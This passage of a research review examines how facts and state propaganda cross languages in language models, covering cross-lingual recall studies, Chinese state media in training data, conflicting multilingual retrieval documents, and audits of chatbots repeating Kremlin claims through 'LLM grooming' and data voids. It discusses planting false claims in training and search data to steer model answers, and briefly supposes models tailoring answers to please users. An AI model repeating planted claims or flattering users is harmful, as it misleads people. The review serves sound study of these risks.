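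Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, got models to search their own memory through other languages. In one version, they told a model to translate the question into English, answer it there, and translate the answer back. In another, the model first considered where the fact might come from and then chose a language itself. They tried these methods on six models, without web access or further training, and measured how often the answers were right outside the source language. (This is plain accuracy, so the figures can't be compared with transfer scores.)

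On ECLeKTic, going through English raised accuracy by 9 points, and letting the model choose a language after thinking about the fact's origin raised it by 15. Reasoning in the query language added only 6, so most of that 15-point gain came from changing languages rather than from the extra thinking. The best method raised accuracy by up to 21 points.

Models that chose the language themselves also did slightly better than models told to use the source language (53.1% against 51.0%), perhaps because the language of the Wikipedia article isn't always the one in which a model recalls a fact best. Changing languages also helped on a separate set of general facts available in every language tested, so failures of recall aren't limited to foreign knowledge.

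Transfer can therefore change with how a model reasons. When Bajpai and colleagues turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning, its transfer score fell from 66.0% to 44.9%, although the model had the same knowledge in both cases. The reasoning was about 95% English regardless of the question's language, but the researchers did not see the model translate whole questions into English first. An assistant that reasons for longer, or learns to consider where a story comes from, might find the Hausa account of the hospital when a quicker answer would have missed it, and the nurse's mention of Katsina provides a clue.

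### Why the scores are so much higher than in pretraining experiments

Transfer scores of 60% or 70% are compatible with the results of Gaber and colleagues, who found that reading a fact in another language did almost nothing compared with reading it in the query language. A transfer score measures whether the answer is correct in the other language, without comparing the effect of foreign and native text. If 10,000 German pages teach a model to name Tobias Meister in Hebrew, the fact has transferred completely, even if ten Hebrew pages would have done the same.

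The ECLeKTic facts probably also appeared many times in training. Developers often repeat Wikipedia in training, and a subject whose Wikipedia article people read is likely to appear on other pages in the same language. Goldman and colleagues therefore assume that each fact appeared several times, but they could not count how often.

They also assume that a missing Wikipedia article means little or no text in that language. But the name of Brad Pitt's German voice actor could easily appear on an English film site. A few such leaks would matter a great deal because a model learns the most from the first few exposures. On the curve that Gaber and colleagues fitted, ten exposures in the query language bring log(11)/log(1,001), or about 35%, of the gain from 1,000. Ten stray English mentions could then improve a model's answers in English more than a thousand German mentions would. Some questions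 can also be answered without knowing the particular fact. For example, anyone who knows that Bremerhaven is a German city can answer the ECLeKTic question about which country AFN Bremerhaven was located in.

In the Persian experiment, which used the same formula for transfer, about three-fifths of the model's gain over the floor depended on Persian text about the subjects. This gives an idea of how much the score can be inflated when a model has read a fact in both languages. The effect on ECLeKTic should be smaller because its facts are much rarer outside their source language.

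Model size explains only part of the difference. Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found that transfer improved quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a model five times larger added only about seven points. Gemma 3 1B still scored 32.1%, although it is smaller than the larger models in Gaber and colleagues' study. Larger models mostly know more facts to begin with. Exposures, leaks and reasoning probably account for much of the rest, though no one has measured how much each contributes.

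The real rate for a claim that exists in only one language is therefore probably well below the ECLeKTic scores. It may be higher in a large reasoning model than in the small models that learned about Cultramive. A story on one Hausa website is closer to the pretraining experiments, because the model sees it only a few times and it does not appear in other languages. If Hausa radio stations and news sites repeated the story for months and someone wrote a Hausa Wikipedia article about it, the ECLeKTic scores would be a better guide.

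### Training models to agree across languages

Developers want models to know the same things in every language, so they have good reason to improve transfer. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this. They turned 58,807 facts from the database Wikidata into multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, including Swahili and Bengali, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on most of them. Before this training, OLMo 2 gave the right answer in all 12 languages for only 1.7% of the test facts, and Qwen 2.5 for 5.3%.

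DCO, the method that improved this most, trains a model to favour the same answers whichever language the question is in. It raised the two figures by 4.7 and 6.5 points. But DCO made almost no difference when Qwen had to write an answer instead of choosing from a list.

Another method, a version of GRPO, rewards right answers, adds a bonus when all 12 languages are right, and concentrates on facts that the model gets right in only some languages. It raised the share of facts that Qwen got right in all 12 languages by only 2.4 points, but it raised Qwen's accuracy on open questions by 9.4 points in languages used for training and 8.2 points in others. In one example, OLMo had arrived at "London" internally but failed to produce the Spanish "Londres", and GRPO training strengthened that last step. No method was best at everything. Further pretraining on translated talks lowered both models'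 accuracy on open questions by 5 to 12 points, depending on the model and the languages.

Methods that help true facts cross between languages would probably help false ones too, though none of these studies tested this by planting a claim and then training the model to be more consistent. DCO encourages agreement whether or not the shared answer is true, and von Rad and colleagues warn that incorrect associations could also become more consistent. Their results show a sign of this. After DCO training, the share of facts that OLMo got consistently wrong across all 12 languages rose from 1.5% to 4.1%, and Qwen's rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

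These shares hardly changed with GRPO, presumably because it rewards only correct answers. That protects the facts on the training list, whose answers someone has already checked. Nobody would have put the Katsina story on such a list. If GRPO works by making whatever a model has learned in one language easier to retrieve in another, it could also make the story more likely to reach the nurse.

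## State-controlled media and what models say in each language

The pretraining experiments suggest that a claim must be repeated a great many times in one language before it surfaces in another. A government that controls the press can repeat a claim that often. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that such control already affects the answers of commercial models, because the controlled press ends up in their training data. The paper contains six studies, five of them about China. They mostly measure how favourably a model describes a government, not whether it repeats a particular false claim. The researchers changed a model's training text and observed the effect in only one study. In the others, they looked for state text where models could learn it, or checked whether answers vary by language as such learning would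 predict.

### Official wording in the training data

Waight and colleagues used two text collections that the Chinese state had written or approved. One has about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that, according to an earlier analysis, followed scripts from the central government. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers compared both with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

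About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly this rate, but pages that mention Chinese leaders and institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%. These higher rates matter more for a question about the Communist Party, since a model learns about the Party mainly from pages that mention it.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most were pages that shared some passages with an official article rather than reprinting it, and the researchers think this is mainly because standard official phrasing has spread across the Chinese web. Counting state media by web address, as Li and colleagues did to get their figure of 0.2% for Chinese, can therefore miss most of the text that official sources have shaped. But some matches may just be companies or local offices using stock phrases.

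Waight and colleagues also report about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because they found the state text by its wording but the Wikipedia pages by their web address. When they searched for both by wording, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of commercial models this way, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state text from other Chinese web text, and gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models produced a nearly identical ending for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web. In a sample of web pages, the openings of the state phrases had more varied endings than those of the other phrases,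 so the state phrases weren't easier to guess.

The models could also complete some longer passages from scripted articles, including Xi's condolences to Lebanon after the 2020 Beirut explosion and the announcement of an interest rate cut. Many newspapers had printed these passages, and they contain nothing false. The test is good evidence that commercial models were trained on official text, but it can't show whether that text changed how they describe the government.

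### Adding state news to a model

To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that followed government scripts
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX that shared little wording with state text, matched by length

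Each copy was trained on up to 64,000 examples and then given the same instruction training, almost all in English, so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had received only the instruction training. If the Chinese text had no effect, GPT-4o should have rated the answer from the copy trained on it as more favourable to China about half the time.

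After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, at most 3.3 million tokens, the model gave more favourable answers almost 80% of the time for questions in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on the full amount of scripted news denied it and called China a democratic country, while the copy trained on general web pages still said China was an autocracy.

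The copies differed only in the Chinese text they were trained on, so that text must have caused the differences in their answers. But government scripts don't account for all of the 80%, because general Chinese web pages moved the answers in the same direction. This may be because of what Chinese people write, or because any training in Chinese changed how the model answered. The extra effect of scripted news over the matched articles and web pages is the better estimate of what the scripts added. The percentages show how often answers became more favourable, but not by how much. The conclusions also held for Llama 3.1 8B, and when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own.

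One of *Nature*'s reviewers objected that commercial models are trained on state text mixed with neutral and critical material, whereas these copies were trained almost entirely on state text. Waight and colleagues replied that the commercial mixture contains a lot of state text on political subjects, but agreed that they can't tell how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. Their models also saw the state text late in training, when it tends to have more influence. Like Lu and Koehn's experiment with false news, this one better resembles continued pretraining on a small language.

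### How far the slant spread

The researchers also used several other languages to ask the copies trained on scripted news the same questions about China. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, smaller in Korean, and generally weaker in languages with other writing systems, such as Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers also became more favourable, though less than answers in simplified Chinese, the form used in mainland China and in the training articles.

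Traditional Chinese is mostly another way of writing the same language, so the large effect there is weak evidence of transfer between languages. The effect in Japanese is better evidence. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, often with related meanings, and this kind of overlap helped in Gaber and colleagues' experiments. The weaker effect in English also fits their results.

Still, some of the slant did reach English, whereas Lu and Koehn's invented facts hardly crossed. One reason may be that the model had learned English before it was trained on the Chinese news, as Lu and Koehn's had before it was trained on the false articles. Another may be that a favourable attitude carries over more easily than a fact. A model can describe the Chinese government more warmly without recalling any particular article, but it has to recall the details of the Katsina story to repeat it.

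### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned the same slant, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. They asked it 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects, each in both languages. They then translated each pair of answers into one language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which answer came from the Chinese question.

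The assistants found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For the other subjects the average was 52.8%, close to chance, though the assistants leaned clearly towards the Chinese version for some questions and the English version for others.

A larger test used 828 questions about six countries, with a language model as the judge. These are the results for China:

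| Model | Answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap, so scale alone doesn't seem to remove it. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with figures between 53.5% and 77.8%. Using human labels to correct for the judge's errors changed the results little.

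The gap also appeared with 822 real questions from ChatGPT users and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in their ChatGPT sample opened with Chinese politics, and nearly half of those asked for help writing something, such as a school essay.

The researchers varied only the language of the question, so these tests show that language changes the answer, but not that state media are the reason. They also can't show whether Chinese state text has affected English answers, because English is the standard of comparison. If it has made those answers more favourable too, the gap between the languages understates its influence. A company could close the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers, but any slant that had reached the English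 answers would remain.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues report on the paper's companion website that they replicated the results with models that were current when the paper appeared in 2026.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high

A smaller comparison found the same order of languages. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The researchers, from Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, used a model to turn 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions without names, places or dates, for example about the social effects of corporate layoffs. GPT-4o labelled an answer as propaganda if it found even a slight sign of any of five features, such as official slogans or agreement with state narratives.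 It labelled anti-American answers separately.

| Language of the question | Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | Propaganda, o3-mini-high | Anti-American, DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-American, o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0% |

The rates are low partly because most of the questions had no connection to Chinese politics. For simplified Chinese questions about international relations, the rates were higher, at 23% for DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for o3-mini-high.

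The OpenAI results are more useful here because China's government doesn't regulate OpenAI. Even so, 58 of o3-mini-high's answers in simplified Chinese received the propaganda label, compared with two in English. Training text could explain this difference, but so could the method. Huang and colleagues did not translate the answers into one language before GPT-4o judged them, and official slogans may be easier to recognise in Chinese. Some of the Chinese questions also already contained official mainland terms. One person checked a sample of the labels and confirmed 80% of the propaganda labels for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for o3-mini-high, so the true difference between the two models may be smaller than reported.

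Waight and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found its answers about China more favourable than GPT-4o's for 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. Huang and colleagues counted only one English answer as propaganda, but the two findings are compatible because Waight's questions asked directly about Chinese leaders and institutions. Waight's finding suggests that a developer's own choices, or the laws it works under, can affect every language at once, while the slant in the American models depends much more on the language of the question.

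### Press freedom in 37 countries

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Finland. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its government's control of the press could affect much of the material in that language about the country's politics. For each country, they put about 134 questions about the country, its institutions and its leaders to four GPT and Claude models, in both the national language and English. They then compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

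In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the national-language answers were less favourable. The researchers checked the result in several ways:

- It held when they replaced English with Spanish, and with Chinese for every model except Claude Sonnet.
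- It held with other measures of censorship and media freedom, though less clearly for a government's technical capacity to censor.
- It generally disappeared when they asked about the United States in the same languages, so the models weren't just more positive about everything in those languages.

This is still a correlation, and only ten of the countries fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom. Those ten differ from Finland or Denmark in many other ways, including how much text exists in their languages. The index also covers journalists' safety and finances, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the government writes the news. India, for instance, is in the lowest category despite its large private press. The differences were much smaller for questions about leaders than for questions about countries and institutions, especially with the Claude models, which may avoid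 judging politicians.

The comparison provides little direct evidence about Hausa, since Afrikaans is the only African language in it. If the same mechanism works in Hausa, it may favour the outlook of foreign public broadcasters more than that of any Nigerian government, because those broadcasters seem to supply most of the state media text in Hausa.

### Other explanations for the gap

Waight and colleagues accept that no single study settles the matter. They argue that media control is the best explanation because it accounts for all six results, while each alternative accounts for only some. How convincing this is depends on how well the alternatives explain the results.

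People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without government influence. The training experiment partly supports this, because general Chinese web pages also made answers more favourable. But scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on similar topics, which patriotism among ordinary writers can't explain. If patriotism were the only cause, one would also expect answers in Danish to favour Denmark, and they don't. Writers' own views and state control are hard to separate completely, because censorship also removes criticism from what ordinary people publish.

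A model might also infer from a Chinese question that the user is Chinese, and tailor its answer to please them. The comparisons between languages don't rule this out for commercial models. Even the lack of a favourable gap in free countries could be due to tailoring, because a model could have learned that Danes expect criticism of their government. The training experiment shows that a slant can arise without such tailoring, as nobody rewarded those models for pleasing Chinese users. Researchers could test a commercial model for tailoring by asking in Chinese while stating that the user is from Taiwan or the United States. If the favourable tone vanished, tailoring would be the more likely cause.

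Companies' own training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Developers may have taught their models to discuss authoritarian governments critically, mostly with English examples, and this could have affected English answers more than Chinese ones. One result gives this some support. When the researchers translated the instruction examples for their Llama models into Chinese, the state news had less effect on Chinese answers. But this training wouldn't explain where the slant came from in the first place. The two causes probably work together, with state media text creating the slant and later training in English removing less of it from Chinese answers.

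There is strong evidence that state text can slant small open models. In commercial models, media control probably contributes to the gap between languages, but nobody can say how much of the gap it explains without access to the companies' training data.

### Text that nobody wrote for models

The Chinese articles were not planted. Many predate chatbots, and Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has been unintended. A model learns from a page the same way whatever the writer's intent, so the training result should also apply to deliberate planting, though few people planting claims could match a decade of coordinated news. The researchers expect the most influence from institutions that publish heavily on a subject, repeat the same phrasing, and use a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. The Katsina story meets only part of the last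 condition, since Hausa is scarce in training data but has many speakers outside Nigeria.

They also tested the idea on facts instead of attitudes, using childhood vaccination schedules, which health ministries publish in much the same words year after year. They collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language but without naming the country, how many months old a child should be for a given dose.

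In every language, the models gave the American schedule most often, between 65% and 78% of the time. Many countries recommend the same ages as the United States, but even where the local schedule differed, the models gave the American age for 51% to 69% of doses. For these doses, GPT-4o gave the local age an estimated 8% of the time when 60% of a language's speakers lived in the country, and 17% when 98% did.

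Local official text had some influence on answers in languages spoken mostly in one country, but the models usually followed American guidance. A false schedule planted in a small language would have to compete with that guidance, just as the health ministry's real schedule did.

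## Assistants that search the web before answering

Once a search has found a page, a model has little trouble using it even if it is in a foreign language, as Goldman and colleagues saw when they supplied the source text with their ECLeKTic questions. But a real search usually returns several pages, sometimes in more than one language, and they may contradict each other.

### The same documents with the question in another language

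Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, tested what models do with two documents in different languages. They searched the edit histories of the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali Wikipedias for facts added since 2020 that the English article on the same subject lacked. A language model then wrote questions about each fact in both languages. The resulting set, called WALDO, has nearly 12,000 questions.

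One test question is which television station broadcast a rare interview with the businessman Shintaro Tsuji about his opposition to war. The Japanese article names TV Tokyo. In the first version of the test, the English article doesn't mention the interview. In the second, the researchers added a sentence to the English article that names Nippon TV instead, so the two articles conflict.

Each model received both documents in random order and answered the question once in English and once in the other language, with nothing else changed. The researchers kept only facts newer than the model's training data and questions the model got wrong without the documents, so that it had to rely on them.

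They then measured how often each model gave the original fact, TV Tokyo in this example. The gap is that rate for questions in the other language minus the rate for questions in English. These averages, calculated from the results for each language, give the five languages equal weight:

| Model | Gap when English lacks the fact | Original fact given under conflict, asked in the other language | Original fact given under conflict, asked in English | Gap under conflict |
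|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 points | 82% | 13% | 69.0 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.1 points | 69% | 16% | 52.8 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 18.2 points | 63% | 11% | 52.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 points | 70% | 19% | 50.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5 points | 80% | 29% | 51.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 points | 76% | 27% | 48.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.3 points | 82% | 29% | 52.4 points |
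| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 points | 90% | 21% | 68.3 points |

When only one document contained the fact, the five larger models nearly always found it, whichever language the question was in. The three small open models had gaps of 12 to 18 points. Aya Expanse had the largest gap, even though its developer trained it specifically to work in many languages.

When the documents conflicted, every model tended to follow the one in the language of the question. On the Japanese material, GPT-5.5 gave the original fact 97% of the time when asked in Japanese and 25% when asked in English. It had almost no trouble reading across languages, yet its gap between question languages was the second largest when documents conflicted. Each model answered a different set of questions (968 for GPT-5.5 and 5,129 for GPT-4o), so differences of a few points between models mean little, but there is no sign that newer models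 do this less.

The habit also doesn't seem to depend much on how much text is available in a language. On the three open models, Ki and colleagues could measure the probability each model assigned to the original answer. By that measure the gap was larger for Bengali (28 points) than for French (13 points), but the answers themselves didn't show this pattern.

The researchers checked whether the test's design had produced the result. When they added the correct fact to the English article, the gap mostly disappeared. They also tried 100 questions with four extra pages from a web search, and the gaps under conflict were still between 44 and 68 points.

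The instructions probably made the preference look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. Models had to answer in one sentence and cite only the most relevant document, which left little room to say that the sources disagreed. The researchers also turned off written reasoning in the commercial models where they could. An assistant without these restrictions might mention both accounts.

### What this means for a planted claim

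WALDO suggests that a planted claim crosses languages most easily when nothing contradicts it. On the first day, the Katsina story exists only in Hausa. If the assistant finds the page, it will probably pass the story on to the nurse in English. Once an English-language newspaper reports the hospital's denial, she is more likely to get the denial, but someone who asks in Hausa may still get the story.

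The test closest to that second stage is a variation in which Ki and colleagues swapped the facts, so that the English document was right and the one in the other language was wrong. The models gave the right answer 68% to 86% of the time when asked in English, but only 16% to 29% of the time when asked in the other language. A denial published only in English would therefore do little for Hausa speakers, and the health ministry would need to publish it in Hausa too.

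English speakers aren't fully protected either. Between 14% and 32% of the English answers did not give the right fact, although some of those may have been wrong in other ways. Both documents were also Wikipedia articles, which look equally trustworthy. A model might give less weight to an unknown Hausa website than to a national newspaper, whichever language the question is in.

WALDO also leaves out the search step by giving the model both documents, so it can't show how often an English question would bring up the Hausa page.

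The preference can be trained away, at least in small models. Ki and colleagues gave the three open models a little extra training on examples where they knew the right answer, and the gap fell from around 60 points to less than 5. Turning off eight attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, narrowed the gap by only about 5 points. But the extra training used only examples in which the English document was wrong, and the models still picked the right fact most of the time when the English document was right. They may have learned to spot sentences that another model had altered rather than to treat languages evenly, and that skill would be less useful against a lie that a person wrote.

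### Three languages and one election

Audits of real assistants include the search step. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. The answers came from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, published the study, which counted how often an answer cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences:

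| Language of the question | Answers citing a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

Latvian did best even though it has much less text online than English or Russian. This suggests that a shortage of text is not enough by itself to expose people to hostile sources.

Who publishes in a language seems to matter more. The Russian state publishes a lot of news in Russian, and an assistant that searches in Russian will find it. Latvian outlets cover their own election closely, and there is presumably much less Russian state material in Latvian. The preference that WALDO measured would widen the difference, because a model that finds pages in both languages will tend to follow the Russian ones when the question is in Russian.

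The researchers also found that in Sweden, 20.9% of the Russian-language answers about the 2026 election cited hostile-state sources. They attribute the higher rate in Latvia to the country's Russian-language media environment, which Russia has long tried to influence. The rates varied substantially between assistants.

Few of the hostile citations were to text planted in disguise. The Pravda network, despite its 15 million articles, accounted for only 1% of them, while most went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Citations did not increase as the election approached, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that how the assistants choose sources explains the differences better than a coordinated campaign does.

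These percentages measure how often the assistants cited state-linked sources, not how often their answers were false. The researchers found the answers generally factual, and an assistant can cite the Russian news agency TASS for something as harmless as the date of the vote. They criticized the assistants for rarely telling users that a source was linked to a state. Citation rates alone also don't show how much information crossed between languages, because an English answer that cites TASS may have used a claim TASS had already published in English.

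Counting citations can also miss claims that come through a respectable source. *Experiment* (2025), by the Baltic investigative newsroom Re:Baltica, found no direct propaganda sources in chatbots' Latvian answers, but found Kremlin messages in the Wikipedia articles those answers cited. In the same test, Claude's answer in Russian described the occupation of the Baltic states as events related to their "accession" to the Soviet Union, then added that most of the international community considers it an occupation. The other chatbots clearly called it an occupation.

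Latvian may also be unusually well protected for a small language, because Latvia has a professional press and its own election is the kind of subject that press covers best. Chatbots did worse in a test in Armenia. In March 2026, fake videos showed two foreign rock musicians criticising the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and fact-checkers at CivilNet, an Armenian news site, exposed them. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Pashinyan (*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*). The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers.

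Gemini did so in Armenian, where the claim didn't need to cross languages. The fake videos may not have caused all 11. Claude's Russian answer named Serj Tankian, the singer of System of a Down, who wasn't one of the musicians in the two videos, and Hovhannisyan and colleagues could find no such criticism from him. Claude may have picked up a related rumour or guessed, and a broad question about "artists" leaves plenty of room for either. Twenty-four answers are too few to rank the languages, but they do show that a published correction isn't always enough.

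### Questions built around data voids

The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The non-profit tested how assistants answer when there is little or no reliable coverage of a topic. It wrote questions based on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely mentioned, then put them to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search.

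One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to the researchers, it had not, which is why no mainstream outlet had reported a capture. One of Mistral's answers began with "Yes". Claude said that Russia's Defence Ministry had announced the capture, but that it could find only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation.

Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%. But "repeated" covers both of those answers about Volnoye, although Claude's is close to what a careful journalist would write. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it and presented it as true in 28%. For Mistral, the figures were 20% and 48%. Claude therefore presented the claim as true in about 20% of all 128 answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

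Both figures estimate what happens when someone asks about a claim in a data void, because the researchers chose the questions for their lack of good sources. They do not estimate how often ordinary users receive false claims. The nurse's question falls in a data void, since only one website has reported the event she asks about. A rate from a broad set of news questions would be much less useful to her.

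The two models did about equally well at avoiding the claims, which is surprising because they differ widely when they answer without searching. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Claude models took the top places and Mistral's were in the bottom third. gentic.news, an AI news site, notes that these models had no web search. The model versions and questions differed from those in the search test, and a Claude model graded the answers, though disinformation experts checked its grading. Still, a plausible reading is that good training doesn't stop a model from repeating the only account it finds, and that it seems to help more with getting the model to add a warning.

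Even the same model can treat a claim differently from one answer to the next. The Global Disinformation Index asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times. In different answers, it found no evidence for the claim, repeated it with a warning, attributed it to Russia without comment, or stated it as fact.

The organisation also tried blocking bad sources by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and compared 34 pairs of answers. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the block, but for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, and the sample was too small to show a difference either way. Perhaps other sites had already copied the claims, or the wording of the question was enough to produce agreement. A list would also have to include the source before anyone asked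 about it, which is unlikely for a new website in Hausa.

### NewsGuard's audits and the argument over seeding

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's arguments a third of the time. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's explanation that the network distorts how models present the news by flooding search results and web crawlers. NewsGuard had found at least 207 provably false claims on the network's sites. Its report became the best-known evidence for "LLM grooming", the idea that Russia seeds the web with text so that chatbots will repeat it.

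NewsGuard had used a similar method before the 2024 US elections. According to an account on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website, it tested ten chatbots with 57 prompts each, based on 19 false narratives from 167 sites posing as local news outlets. NewsGuard also reported a misinformation rate of 36.67% for Mistral, according to gentic.news, which gives no date for the figure. That rate would fit 11 answers out of 30, so a few different answers could change it substantially.

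*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025, reported a very different result. In April 2025, researchers from the universities of Manchester and Bern put 13 questions in English about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

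They also varied how obscure the questions were. Three were about familiar claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's report, and five closely followed stories that only the Pravda network carried, such as one about 13 Pentagon-supervised laboratories in Armenia. None of the 96 answers about the familiar claims cited a Pravda site. There were 14 such citations in the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in the 160 answers about the Pravda-only stories.

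The researchers argue that if the network had groomed the chatbots, its sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, the sites appeared where there was little else to cite. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that Pravda does so, because it copies and translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject.

This is good evidence that the network hadn't crowded out reliable reporting on well-known subjects. It is weaker evidence about intent, because a network that copies everything will fill many voids without its operators having to look for them, and they may be satisfied with that. The 96 answers also came from only three familiar questions, each asked many times, so the zero rests on fewer than 96 independent cases. The study didn't rule out that the chatbots invented some of the false answers themselves,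 though the researchers think this unlikely because different chatbots supported the same claims.

Much of the disagreement disappears if seeding explains why a false page exists and a data void explains why an assistant uses it. NewsGuard's own McKenzie Sadeghi combines the two in *AI and Data Voids* (2025), which describes how propagandists exploit gaps in online information. An article on Riddle, a website about Russia, also argues that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other.

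A case from the 2026 US midterm elections had both elements. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. English has more text than any other language and the race was prominent, but a new accusation starts with no reliable coverage in any language. As with the Katsina hospital, the void was in coverage of the specific subject.

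The data void explanation doesn't fit every finding. In the Latvian study, hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The apparent conflict with the Manchester and Bern study seems to come from which sources each study counted. The Manchester and Bern figures are for Pravda sites, which may be cited only when they have little competition. The Latvian figures mostly reflect established state outlets such as TASS, which cover a wide range of topics and can rank well even against many alternatives.

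### Why the rates range from 4% to 71%

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) is an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The Odessa Journal reports that the audit used 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and that 18% of answers referred to Russian state or pro-Kremlin media.

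| Test | Subject of the questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the network's arguments | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 Kremlin claims, three of them familiar | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | The same claims | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine | Citing Russian state or pro-Kremlin media | 18% |
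| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | Citing a hostile-state source | 4.0% to 34.6%, depending on language |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

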